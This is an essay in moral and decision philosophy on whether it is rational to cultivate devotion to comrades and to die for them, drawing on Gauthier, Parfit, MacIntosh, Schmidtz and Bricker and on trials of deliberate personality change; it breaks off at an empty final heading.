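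Shemmer (2004) goes further in *Desiring at will and humeanism in practical reason* and finds a use for desiring at will in Hume's example of two farmers who would both gain by helping with each other's harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later will refuse to help first, because he expects that his neighbour, once helped, will have no reason to return the favour. Shemmer argues that the dilemma depends on assuming that nobody can directly and intentionally control his desires, an assumption he thinks has little support. If the neighbour could make himself want to return the favour, both farmers would get their harvests in. This argument is close to MacIntosh's treatment of the deterrer. It shows how useful such control would be, but leaves open whether anyone has it.

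For the soldier, Millgram's positive view matters more than his argument about the pill. In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, he says that adults learn what is important by generalising from experiences that disappoint or pleasantly surprise them. A small child may strongly prefer to throw her food, but her preference is not a good reason to throw it. If Millgram is right, the soldier cannot simply decide that Tom matters, but he can spend a year in Tom's company and find out whether he does. He may first sit at Tom's table for a selfish reason, but what he experiences there can give him a reason to care about Tom.

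### Causing what one cannot choose

Parfit accepts that a person can have a good reason to want to have a desire, and to make himself have it, even when the benefit of having it is no reason for the desire itself. An insomniac cannot fall asleep just by recognizing that he has an exam in the morning, but the exam is an excellent reason to turn off the light. MacIntosh has a similar fallback position. If usefulness cannot change preferences directly, he says, the agent can still arrange for a non-rational process to change them, so long as he subtracts any drawbacks of the process from the expected benefit. This is enough for Kavka's argument, whether or not usefulness is ever a direct reason for caring.

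Schmidtz emphasises habit. He borrows a thought experiment from Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who imagines two levers, one that would free a person of moral scruples and one that would give him the will to do what he thinks morality demands. Schmidtz argues that people already have something like these levers, because each action slightly alters their character. They control their actions directly, but their character only through a long series of actions.

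A habit is not the same as a commitment. In Schmidtz's example, Kate may check her mailbox twice a day without being committed to it. She may also be committed to standing by her husband if the police arrest him for drunk driving, although this has never happened. But by repeatedly supporting him in small matters, she can develop a general commitment that also covers the arrest. The soldier's case has to work in the same way. He can't practise falling on grenades, so he practises smaller sacrifices, such as giving up his blanket.

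Schmidtz also observes that people are bad at noticing changes in their own character. Somebody who damages his character may not feel frustrated, because he has damaged the preferences that would have been frustrated. Improvements can be equally hard to notice. The recruit may believe he is still only being sociable until he refuses a transfer and cannot quite explain why.

The company he keeps can help change his preference. A soldier does not usually pick his own section, but he can pick whom he spends his evenings with. If he spends them with generous people, he will find more to like in them and have more chances to be generous himself.

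Conditioning is a cruder way to change a preference. On one theory that MacIntosh discusses, people acquire new intrinsic preferences by associating things with the satisfaction of desires they already have, as someone might come to love a dinner bell because it comes with food. The recruit gets nearly all his hot meals, warmth at night and relief after danger in the company of the same ten men, so he is likely to grow fond of having them around. But this fondness may not amount to concern for them, since a person can love hearing a dinner bell without caring what happens to it when he is away.

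### Trials of deliberate personality change

Psychologists have tested whether people can change their personalities on purpose. Most of the trials measure the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience). *Volitional Personality Trait Change* (Hudson and Fraley, 2015) reports two randomised experiments, each lasting 16 weeks. People who began with the goal of increasing a trait tended to report increases in both the trait and the everyday behaviour that goes with it.

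Hudson and Fraley also tested two ways of helping people change. One did not work, but training people to make specific plans for what they would do in a given situation helped. On this evidence, a recruit who resolves to be friendlier would do better to resolve to offer Tom a cigarette after each watch.

In the largest of these early trials, Stieger, Flückiger, Rüegger and colleagues (2021) gave 1,523 participants a three-month smartphone coaching programme (*Changing Personality Traits with the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention*). The researchers randomly assigned some participants to wait a month before starting, and those who started at once reported more change than those who waited.

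Participants who wanted to increase a trait reported an average rise of 0.52 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 70th percentile. Their friends, relatives and partners saw a smaller rise of 0.35, enough to reach about the 64th percentile. Participants who wanted to decrease a trait reported an average change of 0.58, but the people around them saw no statistically significant change. The reported changes were still present three months after the programme ended.

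The randomised comparison covers only the first month, because the people on the waiting list then started the programme too. The larger figures compare participants with how they were at the start, so part of the change might have happened anyway. People who have worked for three months to become more outgoing may also be inclined to report success. Friends' ratings are better evidence, though the friends may also have known what the participants were trying to do.

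Acting on a wish to change seems to matter more than the wish itself. Hudson, Briley, Chopik and colleagues (2019), in *You Have to Follow Through*, let 377 students choose small weekly challenges over 15 weeks, such as starting a conversation with a stranger. Students who completed more challenges changed more in the direction they wanted, but accepting a challenge without completing it did not have this effect. This is what we would expect from Schmidtz's account of habit. However, the students decided how much to do, and those who were already changing may have found the challenges easier.

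The changes studied in these trials differ from the soldier's. Most of Stieger's participants wanted to become less neurotic, more conscientious or more extraverted, none of which involves caring more about anyone else. Becoming more agreeable is closer to the soldier's change. *Lighten the Darkness* (Hudson, 2023) found that people who worked on becoming more agreeable also reported becoming less narcissistic, callous and manipulative. But an agreeable person is considerate towards people in general, whereas the soldier acquires a very strong preference about ten particular men. Someone could become much more agreeable and still be unwilling to die for anybody, and some disagreeable people would die for their brothers.

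A questionnaire about traits may also miss the difference between acting as if one wants something and wanting it. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from a more robust kind of wanting that involves being genuinely attracted to it. A participant who now asks his colleagues about their children every Monday will score higher on a measure of considerate behaviour, whether or not he cares about the answers. The recruit needs to care, since otherwise he gets little of the benefit that led him to make friends.

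The trials show that people can deliberately change fairly general tendencies within a few months, mostly by repeating small acts. The recruit has longer than that, and he lives with his comrades day and night. No randomized trial has tested whether soldiers can come to love their comrades by trying, so we can only guess how many would succeed.

### Remembering why one began

Suppose the recruit succeeds. A year later, he remembers that he set out to make friends because he thought friendship would improve his life. Remembering this might seem to spoil the friendship, just as the gambler's belief about the coin would be spoiled if he remembered adopting it to get ten thousand pounds.

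Schmidtz's example of learning to like vegetables for one's health suggests that a preference can be changed because having it pays. Someone who has learned to like vegetables can still remember that he started eating them on medical advice. If his doctor then told him that they did nothing for his health, he would keep eating them because he liked them, whereas someone who had only learned to put up with them would stop. The corresponding test for the soldier is whether he would still want Tom to get home if Tom moved to another front and could do nothing more for him.

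Remembering the money undermines the gambler's belief because he realises that he has no evidence about the coin. The vegetable-eater's liking is not undermined in this way, since it does not depend on the doctor's advice being sound, and every time he eats a carrot he confirms again that he enjoys it.

The soldier is somewhere between the two. Love of a friend usually involves beliefs about him, for instance that he is kind or good company, and these could be false. If the soldier had taken a pill and woken up devoted to ten strangers, he would have no idea what he saw in them and might reasonably distrust the feeling. After a year of living with them, he knows what he sees in them. Tom, for example, sat up with him through a fever and is funny about the officers. These are object-given reasons for caring, which he did not have on his first day, so he now has the right kind of reason to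 care about Tom even if his original motive was the wrong kind.

The recruit may notice that in another section he would have come to love ten other men. But the same is true of most friendships and marriages, and people don't usually give them up when they realise it. Tom might be hurt to learn that the recruit first sat down beside him out of self-interest. He would have less cause for complaint if the recruit had done so because he was lonely, though loneliness is a self-interested motive too.

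Continuing to rely on the original reason would do more damage than merely remembering it. A soldier who checked every month whether his friendships were still worth the risk, and was ready to drop them if they were not, would be treating his friends as a means to a pleasant life.

A soldier who has come to care as he hoped to will not make such checks. He is therefore unlikely to ask for a transfer, even if his section moves to a more dangerous front than he would have accepted as a recruit.

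## Whether it is rational to fall on the grenade when it lands

Suppose the soldier stays with his section on the dangerous front, and one evening a grenade lands among them. If nobody covers it, the others will die. He is near the door and could get out. He has already had the benefits of friendship, whatever he does now.

Whether it is rational for the soldier to fall on the grenade depends partly on what would make him do it, which might be any of three things.

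The devoted soldier has come to love his comrades. He would rather die than let them die.

The drilled soldier still puts his own life first. He took an army course that trains men to drop on grenades by reflex, because sections trust only men who have passed it.

The resolute soldier also puts his own life first. The men in his section have agreed that whoever is nearest a grenade will cover it. They are good at spotting insincerity, so he could win their trust only by agreeing sincerely. Some philosophers doubt that a rational person could do so, but suppose that he did.

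Suppose all three made the bargain in the earlier invented example, accepting a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 50 years of life for a benefit worth one year, and each has now been unlucky.

### Gauthier's original test

In work from 1984 and 1986, David Gauthier argued that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was rational to adopt. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs his reasoning about nuclear deterrence. Someone who picks the best act on every occasion cannot credibly threaten pointless retaliation, but someone who picks the disposition that will serve him best, and then acts on it, can make the threat and will probably never have to carry it out. The second person does better, so it is rational to be like him. Gauthier thought it inconsistent to accept this and still call the retaliation irrational if nothing had changed except that the threat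 had failed.

By this test, all three soldiers should fall on the grenade. Each had good odds when he acquired the disposition, and he had already allowed for the chance of bad luck.

The view's appeal is easier to see in a less violent case. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, returns to Hume's two farmers and adds that the one whose corn ripens first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. He therefore has nothing to gain by returning his neighbour's help. If he always picks the act with the best consequences for himself, he cannot sincerely offer to help in return, and he harvests alone.

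Gauthier finds it troubling that someone can act successfully on his reasons and still expect to do worse, by his own aims, than he might have done. He concludes that we should judge a way of making decisions by all its effects, including the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it leads to. The farmer gets his neighbour's help because he is ready to return it, so a way of deciding that includes this readiness is rational, and so is returning the help.

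### Gauthier's revised test

In the same article, Gauthier gives up part of his earlier view. When a threat fails, the person who made it learns that making it was a mistake, however sensible it looked at the time. If she carries it out anyway, she ignores what she has just learned.

His revised test applies to commitments, such as sincere assurances, that a person cannot make while intending to break them. Buying a ticket to Boston is not such a commitment, because people can buy tickets they do not intend to use. Someone who has made such a commitment should choose the best act compatible with it, "provided one expects to do better than one would have done" without any commitment. The farmer passes this test, since he is better off exchanging help than harvesting alone. Someone whose threat has failed usually does not pass, because she would have lost less by giving in at the start.

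Gauthier uses a riskier harvest to show that good odds at the outset are no longer enough. Higher numbers stand for a better life. The farmer gets 5 if he works alone. If he and his neighbour help each other, he has an 80 per cent chance of 8 and a 20 per cent chance of 0, so he can expect 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4. This is more than 5, so an assurance that he will return the help looks worth giving. But if his luck is bad, helping in return leaves him with 0 when he could have had 5, so by the revised test he should not help. All he can sincerely offer is to return the help if his luck is good. The neighbour turns this offer down because he can expect only 0.8 × 10 = 8 from it and gets 9 by working alone.

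The resolute soldier faces the same problem with longer odds and a worse outcome. If he falls on the grenade, he will have had a benefit worth one year and lost 50. He would have done far better without the resolution, so by the revised test he should run. The original test uses his prospects at the start of the posting, when his chance of dying this way was 1 in 1,000, while the revised test applies once the grenade is on the floor and falling on it means almost certain death. Kavka's contrast between risking death and accepting certain death supports the soldier's original bargain, but it gives him no reason to fall on the grenade now.

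A soldier who dies young can still have done better than if he had never made the commitment. He might have had only six months left to live, so that he loses half a year by dying but has already gained the equivalent of a whole year from the commitment. Or the commitment might have saved his life. Suppose he was buried in a collapsed trench last winter, and the others went back under fire to dig him out only because they trusted him to do the same for them. By the revised test he should fall on the grenade, because even if he dies tonight, his life will have gone better than if he had never made the commitment and had died last winter.

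Gauthier extends the test from single commitments to policies. A firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices may lose money on one occasion but still be better off than if it had never had the policy, because the benefits it has already received count. He excludes what he calls an apocalyptic threat, which would bring disaster on the person who carried it out. If such a threat failed, the disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained, so carrying it out would be irrational. A rational person who foresees this cannot sincerely make the threat.

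A resolution to die on a grenade looks like the apocalyptic version of a promise. If so, the soldier could not have sincerely made it while accepting Gauthier's revised test, unless he was already dying, and he would have lost the benefits of his comrades' trust. This is awkward for Gauthier, who complained that rational people miss out on valuable opportunities on the ordinary view. He admits that this sometimes happens on his revised view too. But he thinks his earlier view also fails, because a person who carries out an apocalyptic threat knowingly ruins her own life. He thinks no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them will look best from every point in time.

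Gauthier holds that people should normally choose the act that best serves their aims at the time, and that those aims need not be selfish. The devoted soldier's strongest aim is now to save the others, so he should fall on the grenade, whether or not he passes the test for commitments. This extends Gauthier's view, since he leaves changes of values out of his discussion, but the extension seems natural.

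If the drilled soldier's reflex leaves him no choice, a test for choices does not apply to him. If he can stop himself, he should, for the same reason that the resolute soldier should run.

### The bomb and the coconut

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. In his main example, a man and a woman are alone on a desert island and can read each other's intentions. The man has a bomb and has become someone who always carries out his threats. He hopes to make the woman his slave by regularly threatening to set off the bomb. She can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores all threats, and she does. He can see that there is no point in threatening her. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut.

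She knows that they will both die if she refuses. By Gauthier's original test, she should refuse anyway, because she had good reason to become someone who ignores threats. Gauthier at first accepted this, but according to Parfit, he later required that the person still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made her life go better. This requirement seems to avoid the result that she should refuse, since her disposition is about to kill her.

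Parfit then changes the story so that the woman would have died some time ago if she had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps because she would have obeyed an order that proved fatal. Acquiring the disposition did make her life go better, so even on Gauthier's later view she should keep the coconut and die. Someone might reply that death is no worse than slavery, so Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach and that she will soon be free if she hands over the coconut. It is very hard to believe that refusing would be rational.

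The example shows why past benefits are a poor reason for acting on a disposition now. The woman has already had the extra time her disposition gave her, and handing over the coconut would not take it away. Similarly, the soldier whose comrades dug him out of the trench still has the months he gained if he runs from the grenade. His rescue shows that the resolution was worth making, but not that he should now die to keep it.

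The soldier may feel that he owes the others something, though, whereas the woman owes the man with the bomb nothing. Parfit grants that it makes more sense to keep a promise than to stick to a policy about threats. But if the soldier feels his debt so strongly that he would rather die than fail the others, his preferences have changed, and he is no longer the resolute soldier described above. If he feels it less strongly, he may still have a moral duty to stay, but dying would not serve his preferences.

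The drilled soldier is closer to another of Parfit's cases, called Schelling's Case. A robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. The robber, who has seen him take it, gets ready to leave while the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts is crazy, even though it was rational to get into the state that causes it. The drilled soldier's leap is also an unwanted side effect of something useful. If he cannot stop himself, that may excuse him from criticism, but Parfit denies that the strength of a disposition can make an act rational.

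Gauthier argued that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that such policies require only the disposition to perform those acts. The men in the section trusted the resolute soldier because he was ready to fall on a grenade, and they trusted him before one landed, so his death was not needed for the policy to work.

The resolute soldier might also benefit from believing that falling would be rational, since he could then form the resolution more easily. But a useful belief can still be false. Parfit imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that to act rationally, one must be called Bertie and be wearing a pink bow tie.

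These arguments do not show that the devoted soldier should run. For simplicity, Parfit assumes that what people want in his cases coincides with what is good for them, but the devoted soldier wants something very bad for him. He is therefore irrational to fall on the grenade if rationality requires people to serve their own interests, but rational if it requires them to serve the preferences they have.

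### Doing what he most wants

MacIntosh also rejects Gauthier's original defence, but he thinks retaliation can be rational after a threat has failed. In his view, Gauthier and his critics wrongly assumed that the agent's preferences stay the same. If the deterrer has come to prefer retaliation, retaliating serves the preferences he has when he acts.

On this view, the devoted soldier's decision is straightforward because he now prefers to die and save the others. His earlier preferences do not matter, since he no longer has them.

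MacIntosh distinguishes satisfying a preference from enjoying its satisfaction. People make wills because they want their families to have their money, though they know they will not be there to see it. The soldier's preference that Tom should live can likewise be satisfied after the soldier is dead. This is a reply to the objection that the soldier gets nothing out of falling on the grenade, since he will not be alive to see the others get home.

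Falling on the grenade is rational only if the soldier's preference for saving Tom outweighs his other preferences, as MacIntosh stresses in answer to Kavka and the philosopher David Lewis. A soldier who has become fond of Tom but still cares more about living should therefore run. With only a few seconds to decide, he may find it hard to know which he cares about more. A man who runs in terror may have discovered that he valued his life more than he thought, or he may have acted against what he most wanted, as someone afraid of needles may pull his arm away from an injection he badly wants. If he desperately wishes afterwards that he had stayed, that is some evidence that he panicked, though grief could also make him wish it.

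A real soldier may not deliberate before he moves, but his act may still be rational. MacIntosh compares him to basketball players, who train themselves to react without thinking. Their reactions are rational because they help the players win, which is what the players want. If the devoted soldier had also taken the army's course, his reflex would be rational for the same reason. The drilled soldier has the same reflex, but it works against what he wants.

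It is doubtful whether the drilled soldier chooses anything when the grenade lands. MacIntosh compares a mechanism of this kind to a doomsday machine inside a person's head. He also describes a poisoner who puts a slow poison in someone's soup and changes his mind after the victim has eaten it, when there is no antidote. The poisoner killed the victim freely, but he made that choice before the meal. The drilled soldier likewise made his choice when he signed up for the course, so the question of rationality applies to signing up, which was rational at odds of 1 in 1,000.

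### Changing one's mind at the last moment

Suppose that, as the grenade lands, each soldier could press a button to cancel the love, reflex or resolution that is about to send him onto it. The drilled soldier would gladly press it. The resolute soldier has every reason to press it too, unless having made a resolution is itself a reason to keep it.

The devoted soldier would refuse to press the button. Pressing it would end his love for the others, so he would run and they would die, which is the outcome he now ranks last. His old ranking would favour pressing it, but he no longer acts on that ranking. His new ranking therefore gives him a reason to keep it as well as a reason to fall on the grenade. MacIntosh similarly holds that people who have come to prefer cooperating with others are not stuck with a tendency they secretly wish they could lose.

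There are odd exceptions. MacIntosh imagines a stranger who will carry out the deterrer's retaliation for him, but only if he becomes a pacifist. The deterrer would have a reason to give up his preference for retaliation, because giving it up would be the only way to satisfy it. Similarly, suppose love was making the devoted soldier's hands shake, and he could throw the grenade clear if they were steady. He would have a reason to press the button for his comrades' sake.

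Gauthier's original view has more trouble with the button. MacIntosh develops the problem from an argument by Mark Vorobej. Applied to the resolute soldier, it runs:

1. Before the posting, readiness to fall on a grenade is the best disposition to have, because it wins trust at little risk.
2. Once a grenade has landed, the soldier has already had the trust, and the readiness can now only kill him. The best disposition to have is readiness to run.
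3. He still has a moment in which to change his disposition. If it is rational to act on the best disposition, he should become ready to run, and then run.
4. He can foresee all this before the posting. If nobody can rationally intend to do what he expects to be irrational, he cannot rationally resolve to fall.

Gauthier replies that the agent already allowed for the bad outcome when choosing the disposition, so considering it again counts it twice. MacIntosh answers that the situation has changed, because the soldier's readiness could lead to trust or to death before the posting, but can lead only to death once the grenade lands.

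Gauthier could say instead that it is best to be the kind of person who sticks to his dispositions. But once the grenade has landed, it is best to be the kind of person who reconsiders, so the same difficulty returns. Making the disposition irrevocable does not help either. The soldier would then fall on the grenade, but only because he could not do what was now rational by Gauthier's own principle.

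Gauthier could also stipulate that only the disposition chosen before the posting counts. MacIntosh thinks any justification for this would be ad hoc. That may be too quick, because some philosophers think a plan keeps a special authority over later choices, which would give them a principled reason for the stipulation.

### Keeping a resolution

Edward McClennen, one such philosopher, argues that people can be better off as resolute choosers, who adopt plans and stick to them. Schmidtz explains the idea with the example of Kate, who would like to buy a television but never watch game shows. She would rather have no television than watch them. Once she has the television, though, she may most want to watch a game show. If she can rely on herself to keep to her plan, she can have the television without the game shows; otherwise, she should not buy it.

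The case for the resolute soldier is similar. Of 1,000 soldiers who make his resolution and would keep it, we can expect 999 to gain the equivalent of a year and one to lose 49. Together they gain 950 years compared with 1,000 soldiers who cannot make such a resolution and whom nobody trusts. If he runs when the grenade lands, he wants these advantages without being resolute.

These figures show that it is good to be the sort of person who would keep the resolution, but not that the unlucky soldier has a reason to keep it, since the other 999 will have their year whatever he does. His death might help persuade other sections that such agreements hold, but that would benefit other people, and he still cares most about himself.

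Kate's resolution also has two advantages that the resolute soldier's lacks. If she keeps it, she is better off than if she had never bought the television, so she passes Gauthier's revised test. And when she made it, she wanted her later self not to watch game shows, so she is protecting that preference from one that may tempt her later. The soldier never preferred dying on a grenade to running, even when he resolved to do it for the trust his resolution would bring. If he runs, he is not giving in to a temptation that his earlier self would have wanted him to resist.

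Schmidtz thinks that people build up genuine resolve over time, as they prove to themselves that they can carry out their plans. A soldier who had kept many hard resolutions might come to care so much about keeping them that he would rather die than break one. MacIntosh allows for this, since people can acquire a preference for acting on a principle. Such a soldier could rationally fall on the grenade, but his preference ranking would have changed. He would differ from the devoted soldier mainly in dying to keep his word rather than to save Tom.

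### Whether a committed soldier can back out

Schmidtz writes mainly about people like the devoted soldier. He argues that it would be irrational for a person who already has a commitment not to act on it. The soldier accepted the risk of becoming truly committed in exchange for the benefits, and he cannot now act as if he had no commitments.

Schmidtz also holds that altruism is self-sacrifice only when a person gives up something he prefers for something he prefers less. A man who gives up coaching a children's football team to pursue his career in another city may be very sorry, but he has not sacrificed himself. By this definition, the devoted soldier does not sacrifice himself when he dies on the grenade, though the resolute soldier would. This usage is odd, since most people would call the devoted soldier's death a model of self-sacrifice, but it makes clear that he is not acting against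 his own preferences.

Schmidtz thinks a committed person can still reflect. In an emergency, he may question the concerns he would be dying for, and if he has not fully internalised them, he may be able to reject them. But rejecting them diminishes his past and his possible future, because it reveals that his concern was only superficial.

This seems right about a soldier who never cared much about his comrades, but less clearly right about one who did. If he loved them for a year and stopped when the grenade landed, his love during that year may still have been real, just as a marriage that ends in divorce may once have been loving. The thought that he has cheapened his past would trouble him greatly only if he still wanted to be the man his comrades took him for. If he no longer cares about them, it may matter less to him than the next 50 years of his life.

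The resolute soldier may have a reason of this sort. Schmidtz argues that people want to have integrity, and that a person who has it may sometimes act very imprudently. But he says this may not give people reasons to fall on grenades, since the reasons for having a principled character in ordinary life need not hold in an extraordinary case. His example of someone who died for his principles is Socrates, who was seventy and would otherwise have spent his remaining years as an escaped convict. A soldier of twenty has much more to lose. Schmidtz adds that there is dignity in knowing that one's character holds up under pressure, but a soldier who dies at once has no time to enjoy that dignity.

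Schmidtz's argument does not apply to the drilled soldier. It concerns the characters people form through their choices, and he denies that anyone would want to become an automaton.

### Where the views divide

The table shows whether falling on the grenade is rational under each view, assuming that the soldier could save himself by running and would then live another 50 years.

| View | Devoted soldier | Drilled soldier | Resolute soldier |
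|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier's original test | Rational | Rational, if it counts as an act | Rational |
| Gauthier's revised test | Rational, given what he now cares about | Irrational if he can stop himself | Irrational, unless the resolution once saved his life |
| Parfit | Rational by his preferences, irrational by his interests | Irrational | Irrational |
| MacIntosh | Rational | Not a choice, or irrational if he can stop himself | Irrational |
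| Schmidtz | Rational, and running would be irrational | No support | Integrity gives him some reason, perhaps not enough |
| Resolute choice | Rational | No verdict, since he is not following a plan | Rational |

If rationality means serving one's preferences, nobody in the table thinks the devoted soldier should run. The main question is therefore whether the change in him altered how he ranks falling on the grenade against running. If it did, falling on the grenade is the better option by his own standard, and he needs no special theory about dispositions or plans to justify it.

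If the change did not alter his ranking, whether it is rational for him to fall on the grenade depends on whether the reasons he had for becoming ready to die can bind him now. The case that they can is strongest when keeping a commitment leaves a person better off than if he had never made it, as with Kate and the farmer. It is weak for a soldier who will lose 50 years in return for one. The coconut example suggests that it is weak even when the commitment once saved his life.

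A real soldier may have some love for his comrades, some training and a promise to keep, and he may not know which motive is strongest until a grenade lands. If he cares a great deal about the others but more about living, then by his own preferences he should run, however much he would grieve for them.

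## Whether the old or the new preferences judge the change

When a grenade lands, the devoted soldier can defend falling on it by appealing to his current preferences. A year earlier, as a recruit, he ranked that death below the other outcomes. Whether he was right to make friends may depend on whether we judge by his old preferences or his new ones.

### Two offers of five marbles

MacIntosh separates the possibilities with two cases about a man who has no marbles and wants as many as he can get. A neighbour who owns many is tired of guarding them. In the first case, the neighbour will give him five if he comes to want exactly five, because the man will then have no wish to steal the rest. In the second, the neighbour will force five on him, but only if he comes to hate marbles. If he turns down the offer, he gets none.

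The table compares accepting each offer with refusing it, and making friends with keeping one's distance.

| Change | Better by the old ranking? | Better by the new ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Coming to want exactly five marbles | Yes | Yes |
| Coming to hate marbles | Yes | No |
| Making friends, if no fatal grenade lands | Yes | Yes |
| Making friends, if one does | No | Yes |

By the new ranking, friendship is better even in the last row, because a soldier who had kept his distance would have run, and the others would have died. A fatal grenade is therefore the reverse of the second marble case. The man who comes to hate marbles knows that he will later dislike what he gets, whereas the soldier on the grenade gets the better of the two outcomes still open to him, judged by his present preferences. Only his earlier self would object to this outcome, which had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening.

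At those odds the recruit expects to gain, so he and the veteran agree about the policy. The veteran would approve at almost any odds, since he has his friends if no grenade lands and saves them if one does. They disagree only when the risk from devotion exceeds the recruit's break-even point of 2 per cent. At 3 per cent, for example, the recruit expects to lose half a year, while the veteran is still glad he came to care. A veteran who has lost most of his friends, though, may wish he had never had any.

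### Choosing by what one wants now

MacIntosh grants that in the second marble case there seems to be no reason to favour either ranking. But he argues that the man should take the offer, because he must choose by the preferences he has at the time, and he then prefers five marbles to none. His later frustration is no reason to refuse unless he already cares about it.

MacIntosh argues that the man's hatred of marbles is not irrational even by its own standard, although adopting it leads to his getting the marbles he hates. He would still get them if he gave up the hatred. If he later met someone who would spare him further marbles in return for his coming to want them, he should change his preference again.

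MacIntosh also argues that nobody can choose by present and future preferences at once. Suppose I want to spend all my money on films, but at fifty I will wish I had bought a house. If I treat both preferences as mine now, I prefer films to a house and also a house to films, and I cannot act on both. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, adds that a preference gives someone reasons only while they have it. The recruit's old and new preferences therefore never compete, because he should serve the old ones before the change and the new ones after it.

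The recruit can still plan around a preference he expects to have, much as he would plan around bad weather. In MacIntosh's example, someone who most wants a demanding career expects to develop a strong desire for children later, which would probably ruin that career. She should train for a less demanding one, because she is more likely to succeed in it. The recruit can treat his future devotion the same way, counting the dangers it will lead him into without giving weight to the reasons he will then have for facing them.

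Judging by the old preferences also limits what counts as a benefit. MacIntosh objects to Schmidtz's argument that people look after themselves better when they have more to live for. He thinks a fully rational person who most wanted to live would not grow bored and careless, and so would not need a second goal. If so, the argument shows only how to manage a weakness, though MacIntosh grants that Schmidtz is describing people as they are. The objection does little to weaken the case for the recruit, who gets bored like everyone else and also wants company.

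### Three theories of what to aim for

MacIntosh contrasts his view with two others. They disagree about whether a person must still have a preference when its object comes about. In the order in which he discusses them, a rational person should:

1. bring about whatever he now prefers, even if he will no longer prefer it by then;
2. get as much satisfaction as possible over his whole life, counting each preference only while he has it;
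3. pursue only what he wants now and will still want when he gets it.

On the first theory, the man should accept both offers of marbles. On the second, he should accept only the first offer, since he will want the five marbles when they come. On the third, read strictly, he has no reason to accept either, because he will no longer want as many marbles as possible by the time he gets any, and he does not yet want exactly five.

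All three theories support making friends at a risk of 1 in 1,000. The first supports it because the recruit expects to gain by his present ranking, and the second because in nearly every future he will have friends and want them. If the war were likely to kill most of his friends, he might do better alone, since he would otherwise spend years wanting friends he could not have.

On the third theory, he may count the help and good company he wants now and will still want as a veteran, but not the satisfaction of seeing Tom get home, because he does not yet care about that for Tom's sake. If this left only the 0.4 of a year that came from how his comrades treat him in the earlier example, he would still gain 0.35 of a year after subtracting the expected loss of 0.05.

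The theories differ on what the soldier should do when the grenade lands. He most wants his comrades to live, but if he saves them, he will be dead while they go on living. On the first theory this doesn't matter, and he should fall on the grenade. On the other two, their survival does him no good, because he will not be there to want it. If he runs, he will grieve, but he will also have many years to get other things he wants. On the second theory, even the satisfactions of a marriage he has not yet thought of count. So on both theories he should run, unless the rest of his life would be so wretched that he would be better off without it.

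### Preferences about what happens after death

If the second or third theory is right, the recruit is wise to make friends and the devoted soldier is foolish to die for them. MacIntosh rejects both theories because of what they imply about ordinary preferences concerning events after one's death. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a rational person who wants something must also want to be there, still wanting it, when it happens.
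2. A father wants his children to have his money after he dies.
3. He must then want to be dead, so that they inherit, and also alive, so that he still wants them to.
4. Nobody can bring about an impossibility or make it more likely, so nothing the father does could serve this preference.
5. But people do act rationally on such preferences, for instance when they make wills or buy life insurance.
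6. So a rational person need not want to be there, still wanting it, when the thing he wants happens.

MacIntosh argues that even if the father buys insurance for his own peace of mind, that peace of mind comes from the fact that his family will not be poor after his death. If he did not care about that, the policy would not comfort him.

This seems right, and it supports the soldier's wish that Tom should live.

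The argument is less helpful in the second marble case, because the father is dead and cannot mind when his children inherit, whereas the person who receives the marbles is alive and hates them. One could accept that a preference may outlast the person who had it and still deny that a person may do as he likes to his future self. MacIntosh would say that the future self matters to the chooser only if the chooser cares about him now. But most people do care about their future selves, so few would take the second offer to get five marbles.

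### A life judged as a whole

In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) gives weight to the preferences a person has at every stage of life. He asks what prudence would recommend and takes no position on whether it is rational to be prudent.

Bricker begins by noting that we want some things only on the condition that we still want them when the time comes. A diner ordering a huge meal wants dessert afterwards, but only if he still wants it then. Bricker's other case is a man who has devoted his life to writing a masterpiece so that he will be famous after his death. He finishes the manuscript, but as he lies dying he stops caring about fame and would rather not send it to a publisher. If someone had asked him in his youth whether to leave this decision to his altered later self, he would probably have answered "definitely not!" Bricker thinks the man's earlier wishes still count for something.

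The recruit might give the same answer about his wish to live. If so, on Bricker's view that wish still counts when the grenade lands, whereas on MacIntosh's it stopped counting when the recruit's preferences changed. But the recruit, unlike the writer, knew what he was risking, and he left the decision to his later self when he chose to make friends.

Bricker combines the preferences by scoring a whole life according to how much the person values it at each time, then averaging the scores. To explain why he does not add them, he gives the example of a man dying of cancer who has always thought a final year of decline not worth living. Suppose the man gives 101 to a life that ends at fifty and 100 to one that lasts until fifty-one. Adding up a score for each year gives 50 × 101 = 5,050 for the shorter life and 51 × 100 = 5,100 for the longer, so the life he has always thought worse gets the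 higher total. The averages are 101 and 100, which match his preference for the shorter life.

Averaging preferences over a lifetime counts against a soldier who wants to call his death prudent. If he dies at twenty-one after a year of devotion, he wanted a long life, so far as he had a view, for about twenty of the twenty-one years in the average.

When a choice will change what someone wants, Bricker compares how well each possible future self would like his own life. A philosopher can take a job in rural Wyoming or drive a taxi in New York. He hates the idea of living in the country, but if he moved there he would soon prefer rodeos to symphonies and be far happier with his life than he would be as a taxi driver. Bricker thinks he should move, and gives his present dislike of Wyoming much less weight than MacIntosh would.

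Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, similarly holds that what counts is how a person feels about a life while leading it. He considers someone who would prefer to be single if married, and married if single. She will wish she had chosen the other life whichever she chooses, so she should ask how she would feel about each one while living it. The recruit facing a 3 per cent risk has the opposite difficulty, because he will think he chose rightly whether he keeps his distance or makes friends. He too should compare how good each life would be for him while living it, and the life with friends may well be better.

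### A weighted sum for the recruit

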